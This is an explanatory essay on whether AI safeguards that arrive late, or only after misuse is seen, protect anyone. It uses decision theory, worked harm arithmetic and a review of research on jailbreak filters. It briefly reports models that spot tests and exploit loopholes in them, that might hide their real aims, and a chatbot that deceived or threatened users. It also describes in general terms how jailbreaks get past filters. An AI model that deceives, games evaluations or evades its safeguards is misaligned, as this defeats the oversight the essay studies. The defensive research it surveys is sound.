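# Delayed and missing safeguards for new AI risks

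## What does it mean to call a late safeguard no safeguard?

AI companies and the governments that oversee them use safeguards to limit the harm AI systems do. For example, a developer may train a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, a monitoring team may close an account that someone has used for fraud, and a legislature may require companies to report accidents. Some safeguards are in place before anyone is harmed, but many are added afterward, often because people weren't convinced they were worth adopting until the harm happened.

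Critics of waiting argue that a late safeguard against a new danger amounts to no safeguard, because one that appears only after someone has seen the misuse protects nobody from that misuse. The usual reply is that nobody can foresee every danger, and that writing rules for dangers people do not yet understand also does damage.

The argument usually concerns deliberate misuse, but a safeguard can come late for any of the dangers of general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that more than 100 experts helped to produce, sorts these dangers into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic" effects on society such as lost jobs.

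### Three readings of the claim

People use the sentence "a late safeguard is no safeguard" to mean at least three things:

- (a) Any delay is as bad as total absence.
- (b) For a given risk, a safeguard that arrives after the damage is worthless.
- (c) A policy of always waiting for observed misuse leaves every new risk uncovered on its first occurrence.

A late safeguard can still prevent later harm, so the claim that any delay equals absence is false as stated. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article on how industrial societies have handled dangerous technology, describes the usual order of events, in which the clean-up of cars started after millions of dirty ones were already on the road. The rules came too late to prevent people's earlier exposure to the exhaust, but they still helped everyone who breathed the air afterwards. The claim also implies that a country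 that has missed the start of a problem has no reason to hurry, or even to act, which its supporters would not want.

The claim about arriving after the damage is narrower, because it applies to one risk at a time. A lock bought after a burglary won't bring back the stolen jewellery, but it can still protect whatever is left in the house if burglars return. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are a close parallel in AI. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall such a model after release. A safeguard added to the next version therefore has no effect on copies of the last one.

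The claim about always waiting is about a habit rather than any single measure. Suppose a company adds protection against each kind of misuse only after catching someone at it. Each protection may work perfectly from then on, but the company will still have nothing designed for each new kind of misuse when it first appears. Older high-risk industries developed much of their safety practice roughly this way, learning step by step from accidents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) contrasts them with AI developers, who have to prepare for capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged.

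Someone can hold one of these positions without the others. They can grant that waiting leaves first cases uncovered and still think that first cases are usually small and that people learn a lot from them. Or they can think that most late safeguards do plenty of good, but that a late one would do very little against an engineered pandemic. The dispute is therefore about how often the damage is complete before the safeguard arrives, and how often a new risk first occurs with no safeguard in place. The first depends largely on how fast the harm happens and whether anyone can undo it.

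### Safeguards and delay

A *safeguard* is any technical, organisational or legal measure that makes a harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines the term a little more narrowly, as protective measures intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm. The difference matters here because a measure that only limits damage can still be useful after the harm has begun.

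A *reactive safeguard* is one that somebody designs or switches on because of an observed harm or misuse, like a traffic light that a council puts up after a crash. An *anticipatory safeguard* is in place before anyone has observed the harm it addresses. Parents who fit a stair gate before their baby can crawl are anticipating harm to their own child, although they are also drawing on what happened to other people's children. AI developers also used anticipatory safeguards in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that several released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

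A *novel risk* has no past cases from which to estimate its likelihood or form. The first person to leave an electric scooter charging in a hallway overnight had no record of scooter fires to consult. But a new technology does not always bring a novel risk. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that new machines often cause harm in familiar ways, such as through exhaust gases and waste, which people already know how to measure and limit.

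*Delay* is the time from when a harm becomes possible to when a working safeguard is in place. It has three parts, which add up:

delay = detection time + decision time + implementation time

For example, a pipe behind a wall in a block of flats might start to leak in January and leave no visible stain until March. Those two months are detection time. The owners argue until May about who should pay, which is decision time. The plumber cannot come until June, and that last month is implementation time. The delay is five months, but the owners will remember it as three because they count from when the stain appeared.

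Detecting dangerous AI capabilities has become harder in one respect. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use and find loopholes in the tests, so Bengio and colleagues warn that a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. Deciding on a safeguard and implementing it are slow when the safeguard is a law. Major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, while the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month.

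A developer that controls its own product can move faster. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In one step of the argument, the developers commit to bringing the risk back below a fixed threshold within some period, with one month as the working figure, after they identify that it is rising towards that threshold. The month starts only when they identify the rise, and it covers the time to decide on a response and implement it. Another step therefore requires evaluations that put a cautious upper bound on the risk one month ahead, so that the forecast covers the time the developers need to respond.

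### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In everyday speech, a risk is anything that might go wrong, and terms like "AI risk" and "novel risk" keep that loose meaning. Decision theorists use the word more narrowly, and their distinction explains much of the disagreement about waiting.

Under *risk* in the strict sense, a person knows what can happen and what the odds are. An insurer covering car theft in a large city, for example, can multiply the probability of a theft by the size of the loss and compare the result with the price of an alarm. Under *uncertainty*, a person knows what can happen but has no credible odds. A couple who open the first restaurant in a village know that it may fail, and roughly what failure would cost them, but they have no probability to multiply that cost by. Under *ignorance*, a person cannot list the possible outcomes. For example, nobody who bought a car in 1908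 was worried about leaded petrol.

AI dangers spread across this whole range. Scams that use AI-generated content are familiar, but Bengio and colleagues note that systematic data on their frequency and severity remain limited, so even their odds are rough. A novice building a biological weapon with a model's help is a case of uncertainty, because people can describe the outcome but cannot agree on how likely it is. At the far end are dangers nobody is considering yet, which the same survey calls "unknown unknowns".

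Waiting for observed misuse is partly a way to find out how likely a harm is. Enough cases will turn uncertainty into something closer to risk, which an insurer could then price, but getting that estimate requires letting the first cases happen.

### The evidence dilemma and the Collingridge dilemma

AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their effects emerges slowly. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for policymakers the *evidence dilemma*. If a government acts early, it may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society vulnerable.

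They trace the dilemma to a lack of scientific knowledge and a lack of shared information. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and tests before release are a poor guide to how it behaves in use. Developers also know things about their training data and safety problems that regulators and outside researchers do not. Competition makes the dilemma worse even where the evidence exists, because a company that stops to test may lose customers to one that doesn't.

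Early rules can become outdated. For example, some governance schemes use the amount of computation used in training to determine which models need closer risk management. Developers have since found ways to make a model more capable by using more computation when it answers, and a threshold based only on training computation may miss that gain.

An earlier wording of the dilemma gave a stronger warning against waiting. As *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes it, waiting for stronger evidence could "even make mitigation impossible", for instance if capabilities advanced suddenly. The 2026 text describes society as left vulnerable, which is compatible with a late safeguard that still helps. "Impossible" is much closer to the claim that a safeguard after the damage is worthless. The first edition of the survey, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), applies the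 stronger claim to one danger, the loss of human control over AI systems. If progress were extremely rapid, and if models commonly hid their real aims behind good behaviour, then waiting until the risk was clear might not leave enough time for the necessary technical and institutional work. Both conditions are hypothetical, and the same passage describes the probability of loss of control as particularly contested.

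The problem is older than AI. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in Britain, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He began from two conditions for avoiding a technology's bad effects: people must know that the technology has or will have those effects, and they must be able to change it to avoid them (Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). The two conditions seldom hold at the same time. While a technology is young, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

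Collingridge used the car as an example. In 1908 engineers could easily have altered its design, but they could not predict air pollution or the drain on oil. Now that everyone can see these effects, the car is hard to change, partly because technologies develop together and altering one means altering many others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a political reason: a technology attracts people with an interest in keeping it as it is, and those who want controls often lose the first round or two.

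A society that waits can face both of the problems these dilemmas describe. In the evidence dilemma, the problem is mainly the harm that happens before anyone acts. In Collingridge's dilemma, it is that acting gets harder, which in the terms above means longer decision and implementation times.

Collingridge thought that prediction was hopeless, so he recommended decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it at little expense. Croy objects that early in a technology's development, nobody can estimate how much it will cost to keep decisions easy to correct, or whether it will be worth the money. He also doubts that ignorance is usually so complete. He argues that the consequences of the electric car were much easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the car were in 1908. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the environmental record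 also supports a moderate version of the dilemma, because control has tended to lag and then catch up, which counts as success only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has taken each side of the dilemma in turn. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that in 2023 and 2024 there was a high risk that laws drafted ahead of time would create pointless requirements and miss the most important dangers, so his company supported rules about disclosure. He now considers the risks "clearly here", citing what one of Anthropic's models revealed about cybersecurity, and asks for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block releases. He also worries that the first official steps are at least a year behind the technology. He has a stake in such rules because they would govern his company and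 its rivals.

People who work on the most severe dangers tend to think that waiting is unsafe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects "observe and mitigate" for severe harms, though it defers some other risks until more evidence is available. A diverse group wants strong evidence before governments commit themselves, a position that *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes and criticises. For example, a 2024 article with seventeen co-authors asks that risks meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt highly committal policy. The two camps also tend to differ on the burden of proof, meaning who must supply the evidence and what happens when it is inconclusive.

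## When does a delay cost as much as having no safeguard?

Whether a delayed safeguard is as bad as none depends on how the harm unfolds. The four cases below illustrate this with round numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. None is an estimate of a real AI risk.

### Steady harm

Suppose a new kind of bank fraud does the same amount of damage every month until it dies out by itself, because the bank is about to replace the payment system that the fraud relies on. The period over which a risk does its damage if nothing stops it is its *harm window*. If the window lasts w months, and a perfect safeguard arrives after a delay of d months, the share of the harm that it can still prevent is

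max(0, 1 − d/w)

With a six-month delay and a 24-month window, the safeguard prevents 75% of the harm. If the window is only three months, the safeguard prevents none of it, because the fraud is over before the safeguard starts. In this example, a delay at least as long as the window has the same effect as having no safeguard.

The formula treats the safeguard as perfect no matter when it arrives, but rushed safeguards are often worse. Suppose the bank can either block half of the fraud from the first day or spend six months building a system that blocks all of it. Over 24 months, the slow option is better because it prevents 75% of the fraud, compared with 50% for the quick one. Over three months, the quick option is better because it still prevents half of the fraud, while the slow one isn't ready in time to prevent any.

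To choose well, the bank would need to know how long the window is, and with a new risk it usually won't. Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, argues that new AI capabilities can emerge without warning, so harms can appear suddenly and in surprising contexts. That is a reason to expect little notice, but it is weaker evidence about the length of the window, because a harm that starts overnight can go on for years.

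### Growing harm

Now suppose the harm doubles every four months for 24 months. If the first four months bring one unit of harm, the six four-month periods bring 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 units, or 63 in all. Only 7 of the 63 units, about 11%, fall in the first 12 months. A perfect safeguard that arrives a year late can still prevent the other 89%.

Rapid growth is still a reason to hurry, because each further four months of delay lets through twice as much harm as the four before. A safeguard that arrives after 16 months misses 24% of the harm, and one that arrives after 20 months misses 49%.

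The 89% also holds only if the safeguard works on the stronger AI systems of the second year. If it instead stops all of the harm for its first four months, half for the next four and a quarter for the last four, it prevents 8 units in each period. That is 24 units in total, or 38% of the harm. If it stops working altogether after its first four months, it prevents only 13%.

An early safeguard is weakened even more by this kind of decay. If it starts on the first day, loses half its effectiveness every four months and is never updated, it prevents one unit of harm per period, or about 10% of the total. So when harm grows this fast, keeping a safeguard up to date can matter more than starting it early. This strengthens the case for waiting only if the people who wait design for the stronger systems.

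### A catastrophe that may never happen

Some of the dangers that worry people most would do their damage in a single event. Suppose a catastrophe has a hazard of 2% a year, and that a safeguard would cut the hazard to 0.2%. The chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is

1 − e^(−H)

where H is the sum of the yearly hazards. Without a safeguard, H is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. If the safeguard starts after three years, H is 3 × 0.02 + 7 × 0.002 = 0.074.

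| When the safeguard starts | Chance of a catastrophe within ten years |
|---|---|
| Never | 18.1% |
| At once | 2.0% |
| After three years | 7.1% |
| After the first catastrophe | 18.1% |

Delaying a safeguard by three years more than triples the risk compared with starting at once, but the delayed safeguard still provides about two-thirds of the risk reduction that a prompt one would have. Both comparisons are correct, so someone arguing for haste could cite the first and someone defending the delay could cite the second.

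The last row is different because the safeguard starts only after the catastrophe happens. Until then the hazard stays at 2% a year, so the chance of catastrophe is 18.1%, the same as with no safeguard. This is true however good the safeguard is and however quickly officials could switch it on, even if it has already been built and tested.

Acting slowly is therefore a different problem from waiting until the harm has happened. If a safeguard is three years late because a committee works slowly, a faster committee will reduce the risk. But deciding and implementing faster won't prevent the first catastrophe if the committee has chosen to act only after one occurs.

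A safeguard that starts only after the first case can prevent most cases of a common harm but very few of a rare one. If the world can survive the catastrophe and suffer it again, the expected number of catastrophes in ten years is 0.20 without a safeguard and about 0.18 with one that starts after the first. But a scam that occurs ten times a year will probably be noticed within a few months, and a safeguard that starts then can still stop most of a decade's scams.

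Officials can also act after a near miss instead of waiting for the catastrophe. Suppose that near misses occur once every five years on average, independently of the catastrophe, and that officials recognise the first one and act on it immediately. The ten-year risk is then about 9.2%, which is roughly half the risk if they waited for the catastrophe but still more than four times the risk with a safeguard from the start. This estimate assumes that people can tell a near miss from an ordinary mishap.

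### Learning without a second chance

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known version of the argument against waiting for harm before acting. He sorts risks partly by how many people they affect and how badly. The owner of a stolen car can recover from the loss, and a country can recover from a recession. An *existential risk* threatens everyone, and nobody could recover because it would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limit what that life could become.

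Bostrom points out that people learned to manage most dangers by trial and error. After repeated car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters, the survivors changed their habits and institutions. An existential catastrophe leaves no opportunity to do this, so he calls the approach of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from experience "unworkable". He asks instead for foresight and a willingness to bear the moral and economic costs of acting early. He also suspects that people will find it hard to take such risks seriously enough, because nobody has ever witnessed an existential catastrophe.

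The last row of the table supports Bostrom, but his argument covers a small class of events. He counts a world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, among the disasters humanity could eventually recover from. Much smaller harms can still be *irreversible*, meaning that nobody can undo or compensate for them. If a cyberattack shuts down a hospital and patients die, that harm is irreversible for them and their families, but other hospitals can learn from it.

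Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) describes a recent attempt by the think tank Strategic Foresight Group to apply the no-second-chance argument to AI. In its report, the group worries that some AI failures would be too large to learn from, and it names cyber escalation, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation and the loss of meaningful human control.

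The argument fits some of these better than others. Loss of control over a very capable system could plausibly be the kind of event Bostrom had in mind. Large-scale manipulation looks more like the growing harm described above, where a late safeguard can still do a lot of good.

Trial and error is also only one way to learn. Some physicists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, but they concluded before the test that the risk was vanishingly small. Bostrom gives a similar example about particle accelerators, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. Collisions between cosmic rays already release energy at much higher densities without causing such a disaster, which is evidence that accelerators are safe, although he warns that other factors might matter too.

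Accidents in a related field can also give warning. Bostrom describes Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive for mice and accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. The accident led scientists to suspect, without anyone catching smallpox, that a similar change would make the human virus deadlier. Strategic Foresight Group proposes an international exchange for reports of near misses and of failures that testers find, which would allow this kind of learning.

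Bostrom's argument shows that nobody can rely on learning from the catastrophe itself. Whether calculation, testing and smaller accidents would give enough warning has to be judged separately for each danger. Bostrom's list of ways the world might end includes "something unforeseen", for which there would be no calculation to do and perhaps no near miss that anyone recognised.

### The value of keeping options open

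The case for acting before the evidence is in can apply to ordinary decisions that nobody can undo, as well as to world-ending risks. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) concluded that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs will, in important cases, justify some restriction of it. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, retells their example of a virgin redwood forest that the authorities can either keep for recreation or open to clear-cut logging. Keeping the forest leaves the option of logging it later, whereas clear-cutting can't be reversed on any useful timescale.

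As an invented example, suppose that logging the forest would bring in $10 million, and that the standing forest is equally likely to be worth nothing or $16 million. People will know which in a few years. The standing forest's average value is $8 million, so a planner who goes by averages will log it today and collect $10 million. A planner who waits can log the forest if it turns out to be worthless and keep it if it turns out to be worth $16 million. That yields $13 million on average, $3 million more than logging today, so waiting is worthwhile as long as it costs less than $3 million.

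The gain from waiting is the *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using the example of a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will take irreversible decisions too often, even if they care only about the average outcome.

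The result needs three conditions, which Sunstein takes from Fisher's later work: costs and benefits are uncertain, time will reduce that uncertainty, and at least one choice is irreversible. The original proofs also assumed either an all-or-nothing choice or benefits that rise in a straight line. Later economists found cases outside those assumptions where the result seemed to fail. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher reply in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002) that the real exceptions are rather special and probably unimportant in practice. Fisher was defending his own result, but the paper gives proofs and worked counterexamples that other economists can check.

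"Waiting" has two nearly opposite meanings in these debates. In the forest example, it means holding back the logging. In arguments about regulation, it usually means letting the activity go ahead while officials gather evidence. Sunstein calls this "wait and learn" and contrasts it with "act, then learn", where people take precautions first so that they still have a choice when the evidence arrives. The 1974 results support delaying the logging, but they are an argument against delaying regulation whenever the activity has permanent effects.

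### Releasing a model's weights

For AI, the closest match to felling the forest is releasing a model's weights, or trained parameters, because the developer cannot recall them. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and someone finds a dangerous use, it can close accounts, add a filter or withdraw the model the same day. It can do none of this to copies that other people have downloaded, and they can retrain those copies to refuse fewer harmful requests. A company that holds back the weights today can still publish them next year, but if a thief copies them, it can no longer choose to keep them private.

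In the catastrophe example, suppose a developer publishes a model and, three years later, invents a filter that cuts the hazard from 2% a year to 0.2%. If the developer had kept the model on its own servers, the ten-year risk would be 7.1%. But if all of the hazard comes from copies that other people run without the filter, the risk stays at 18.1%, the same as with no safeguard, even though the developer did not wait for a catastrophe before building the filter.

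That comparison leaves out safeguards that do not depend on the model. A company that sells synthetic DNA can screen orders, and a software maker can fix a flaw, whichever model an attacker used to plan the attack. These measures can still reduce harm after a model is released, even if they arrive late.

Releasing a model's weights also gives up less when similar weights are already public, because there is less of a choice left to preserve. Withholding them prevents outside researchers from examining the model closely, and small firms from adapting it or running it without sending data to a supplier. These restrictions bring no benefit if nobody would learn anything about the danger by waiting another year.

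A step warrants special caution when nobody can undo it and there is a serious chance that people will badly want to. Irreversibility alone is not enough. Sunstein notes that losing a wisdom tooth is also irreversible, yet nobody proposes a special principle to protect wisdom teeth. Much the same applies to a small model that can do little harm.

### Rules can be hard to undo as well

Sunstein also makes the main reply to the option-value argument, which is that every choice can lead to irreversible losses. A company that buys equipment to comply with a rule cannot recover all of its money if the government later drops the rule. Cutting fossil fuel use may increase the use of nuclear power, which brings its own lasting risks. He still concludes that the irreversible losses from climate change justify spending more on emissions cuts, because he thinks those losses are larger.

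Politics makes rules harder to reverse. Sims writes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that sunk costs and political inflexibility together make the best policy less protective, and that this effect is often larger than the opposite effect of irreversible environmental damage. An AI company that has paid for an expensive licence might well lobby to keep the licensing rule, if only because the rule keeps out rivals that have not paid.

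In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) works through an example with both kinds of irreversibility. A government can spend $2 billion, either now or in ten years, to end emissions of a pollutant permanently. Each ton in the environment currently does $20 of damage a year. In ten years this will change to either $10 or $30, with equal probability. The expected benefit of acting now is $2.5 billion, so doing so passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

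A government that waits may learn that it never needed to spend money on cutting pollution. Pindyck values the expected saving from waiting at $1.330 billion and the extra damage at $1.243 billion, so waiting is slightly better. This assumes that 2% of the accumulated pollutant disappears naturally each year. If only 1% disappears, the damage lasts longer and the extra damage from waiting rises to $1.492 billion, so the government should act now.

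Greater uncertainty favors waiting. Suppose the damage per ton will become either nothing or $40, so that the average stays the same. Waiting is then better by $506 million, and it is still better when the pollutant disappears slowly. If the damage turns out to be high, the government will adopt the policy in ten years anyway. If the damage turns out to be low, waiting avoids a wasted $2 billion, and the waste is greater if the pollution is harmless.

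This is a problem for anyone who says that uncertainty alone is a reason to act early. However, the government in Pindyck's example can always choose again after ten years, and nothing in the meantime can make that choice pointless. An existential catastrophe would take away the later choice, and a release of model weights would take away part of it. His example fits AI harms that build up gradually much better than it fits either of these.

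The result also depends on how much of the policy's cost can be recovered. By the same arithmetic, if the government could repeal the policy after ten years and recover more than about three-quarters of the $2 billion, acting now would be the better choice even with the original figures. An early rule is therefore easier to defend if it costs little to undo.

### When people learn only by using the technology

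In the forest and pollution examples, information arrives over time whatever people do, but some facts about AI may not. Joshua Gans (2024) studies how fast society should adopt AI when its harms are uncertain. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his study, explains that some harms, such as AI replacing workers, are hard to assess until people use the technology in real markets. Slowing adoption then delays the evidence along with the harm. This argument is weaker if nobody can reverse the rollout, because people would learn about damage they could no longer fix.

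In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume instead that society learns about the risks over time, and they find that it should adopt the technology gradually. They also find that if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth can be a reason to adopt the technology more slowly.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. People learn about a technology by using it more widely, but wider use may make a dangerous one impossible to scale back. They also learn something by waiting, but this delays the benefits. The paper proposes a cap on how fast the technology can grow, which regulators adjust as they learn. In the model, this gives the best guarantee against the worst case, even if regulators don't know how the companies learn. This mathematical result assumes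 that somebody can control the rate of growth.

A developer can expand access gradually when a model runs on its own servers, by admitting a thousand users, then ten thousand, and watching for trouble in between. This isn't possible with published weights. A company that plans to publish eventually could first run the model as a service and learn a good deal, but it would see only what people do when they know the company may be watching.

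## Do safeguards built after misuse stop only the misuse already seen?

Releasing a technology gradually lets people learn from what goes wrong, but the lessons help only if the next problem resembles the last one. Critics of reactive safeguards argue that with a new kind of risk it won't:

1. People who design a safeguard from observed misuse build it around the cases they have observed.
2. The next case of a novel risk will differ from those cases.
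3. So the safeguard will not cover the next case.

The conclusion also assumes that the next case will differ from the last in a way that makes the safeguard ineffective. Whether it does depends on what the designers learned from the last case. Suppose a burglar climbs in through a kitchen window. The owners could put bars on that window, or they could install an alarm that detects anyone moving around downstairs at night. Both measures respond to the same burglary, but only the alarm would catch a burglar who picks the lock on the front door.

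The next case can also differ in its method or in the harm it does. A burglar could use a new method, such as picking the front-door lock. The harm could be new too, such as a fire, which the alarm won't put out and the bars may make harder to escape.

### Testing defences on unseen attacks

Researchers can test part of this argument with *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. They build a defence using some kinds of jailbreak and measure how well it stops other kinds.

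Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much a developer could learn from a handful of examples. They chose six jailbreak strategies, such as putting a harmful request into code, and gave their defences a few successful examples of each. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per strategy, applying the same trick to other harmful requests. The most successful defence used these imitations to retrain a filter that checks prompts before the main model answers them. The researchers tested it on new attacks that used the same strategies and on variants it had not been trained on, such as a different code.

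Retraining the filter after one example of each strategy cut the success rate of the original strategies more than 240-fold and that of the variants more than 15-fold. If 300 variant attacks would have succeeded before, no more than about 20 would succeed afterward. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

Much of the retrained filter's success came from the imitations. Without them, an average of 12% of attacks succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with all of them. Another defence used a language model to write text patterns that matched the known attacks. It also did well against the original strategies, but it lost much more of its effectiveness against variants than the filter did, probably because the patterns closely followed the examples' wording.

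These variants were all versions of strategies the defence had already seen, so the experiment did not test a wholly new one. It also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate on its own if a single harmful answer can do great damage. A developer could tolerate letting 20 scam emails through, but not letting 20 people obtain working instructions for a biological weapon.

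Later experiments used attacks that differed more from the training examples, and several found much larger drops. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama Guard, a filter from Meta, on 100 harmful requests in plain English. The filter blocked 72% of them. When the researchers disguised the same requests in three ways, it blocked 50%, 20% and 12%.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten filters on prompts from public collections and on 145 prompts created for the study. Every filter did worse on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points. The filter with the best overall score fell from 91.0% accuracy on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

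Those gaps may exaggerate the effect of novelty. Many of the new prompts presented harmful requests as business or research tasks, which might be hard for a filter to spot even if it had seen plenty of similar ones. The filters' developers may also have trained them on some of the public prompts, which would inflate their scores on those prompts.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found a more consistent but smaller drop. Fomin, who works at the AI security company Zenity, took 18 collections of harmful and harmless prompts, repeatedly trained detectors on all but one, and tested them on the one left out. Fomin measured how often a detector ranked a random harmful prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one. For detectors built on one of Meta's models, this fell from 99.6% on prompts from familiar collections to 91.2% on prompts from an unfamiliar one. Across four models, the drop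 ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

A detector may learn accidental features of its examples along with the important ones. For example, if all the emails in its training data are harmless, it can score well by labeling anything that looks like an email harmless, but it will then miss an attack hidden in one. Fomin found signs of such shortcuts, but removing the ones he identified barely changed the result, so they may not explain the drop. He also tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap.

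### Defences that carry over

Other experiments have found almost no drop. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts some of a model's attention heads, the components that relate different parts of a text to each other. A version trained only on plainly worded harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, rejected 96.44% of attacks on average, compared with 96.58% for a version trained on three families of attack. Both versions let through about 98% of harmless prompts, so they were not blocking attacks by refusing everything.

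*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports an even better result for attacks that try to make an AI system reveal its hidden instructions. The researchers left out each of four attack families in turn and tested their detector on it. The detector caught 99.98% of the attacks on average, with no false alarms. But the test covers a narrow class of attacks, all with the same aim.

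A defence developed for one category of harm can also work on others. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) concerns models that read images as well as text. The researchers compared 50 successful jailbreaks with 50 refusals in one category of harm to find the characteristic change that a jailbreak causes inside the model. A defence that reversed this change also worked on four other categories, with success rates within 1.8 percentage points of those for the general version.

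Attackers can disguise a harmful request in countless ways, but the underlying request is still harmful, and a successful jailbreak still has to stop the model from refusing. These defences respond to one or the other of those features, so they have a better chance against a new disguise than a defence that looks for familiar wording.

However, in all of these tests the researchers chose the "unseen" attacks from those they already knew about. A real attacker can study a defence and design an attack to get past it. Fomin cites Nasr and colleagues, who did this to twelve recent defences and beat all of them. A score of 96% against attacks that were not adapted to the defence is therefore weak evidence that it would stop a determined attacker.

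### How different is the next attack?

Another weakness in the argument is its assumption that the next case will be different. Most people who misuse a model have no reason to invent a method when they can copy one that already works.

For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. The share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% at first to 5.5% nine months later, when it was still catching over 94%.

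The attacks changed slowly enough that the detector could keep up without human labels. Each week, the researchers retrained it on the new prompts, which it had already classified as attacks or harmless. This cut the share of attacks it missed over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%, while it wrongly flagged only one harmless prompt in 1,000. Retraining it with human labels did no better.

This result calls for caution because most of the attacks in the data simulate what people might have used each day, based on votes on a website where users shared jailbreaks. The researchers also assumed that attackers were not trying to beat the detector, and they excluded attacks that took more than one message.

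Piet and colleagues expected self-retraining to fail against a completely novel attack, since the detector would label it harmless and then be trained on that wrong label. So they built a second system that tests how a prompt affects the model. When the model gives a harmful answer, the system replaces the harmful request in the prompt with ten others and checks whether the model answers those as well. If it does, the rest of the prompt is probably a jailbreak, even if it looks unfamiliar. This system missed more of the ordinary attacks than the retrained detector did, but it caught some machine-generated ones that the detector had missed. It works only after the model has given a harmful answer, so it shortens detection time but doesn't prevent the first case.

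*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests two detectors that compare a stream of attack prompts with every known attack method and raise an alarm only if none of them explains it. The detectors recognised 45.8% and 64.8% of the unseen methods. Adding either one to existing defences increased the share of originally successful attacks that were caught by 7 to 10 percentage points. One detector bases its decision on the 12 most recent prompts, so someone with a new method can make a few attempts before there is enough evidence to raise an alarm.

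Yang and colleagues report better figures for AdaptiveGuard, a filter designed to detect unfamiliar prompts and retrain itself on them. It recognised 95.5% of the new jailbreaks and typically reached its best performance against each kind after two rounds of retraining. But they had trained it on a separate set of jailbreaks as examples of unfamiliar prompts, so it was partly prepared for them.

All of these experiments test new ways of causing harms that researchers already had in mind. A jailbreak filter, however well it adapts, will not stop an AI agent from deleting a company's customer records by mistake, because nobody sent the agent a harmful prompt. Developers have no examples of a novel risk on which to retrain a safeguard. An existing measure, such as a backup of the records, might still help, but only if somebody had made it for another reason.

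### Misuse that nobody sees

A reactive safeguard can only reflect cases its designers know about. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* lists several reasons the known cases are a biased sample.

Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, and users soon found that it sometimes deceived or threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problems but, according to *Pitfalls*, never published a report on the technical and institutional choices that had led to them. Microsoft's engineers could learn from the episode, but engineers at other companies had to guess what had gone wrong.

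Some harms are also hard to measure. An openly racist sentence is easy to spot, so developers can train a model not to write one. Models trained this way still associate some groups with subtler stereotypes, which are harder to detect and correct. Better tests would help, but a review by Ren and colleagues found that many tests of whether a model is harmless mostly measured how capable it was.

The third problem is that a system can work well for a long time before its first disaster. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986. *Pitfalls* argues that those successes contributed to the neglect of safety warnings. The nine flights were also weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a 10% chance of disaster on every flight would still complete nine in a row about 39% of the time.

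People had evidence of danger from the warnings before the explosion, though not from the record of completed flights. Someone who insists on seeing a harm before acting may ignore a worn part or a worried engineer, even though noticing them takes no special foresight.

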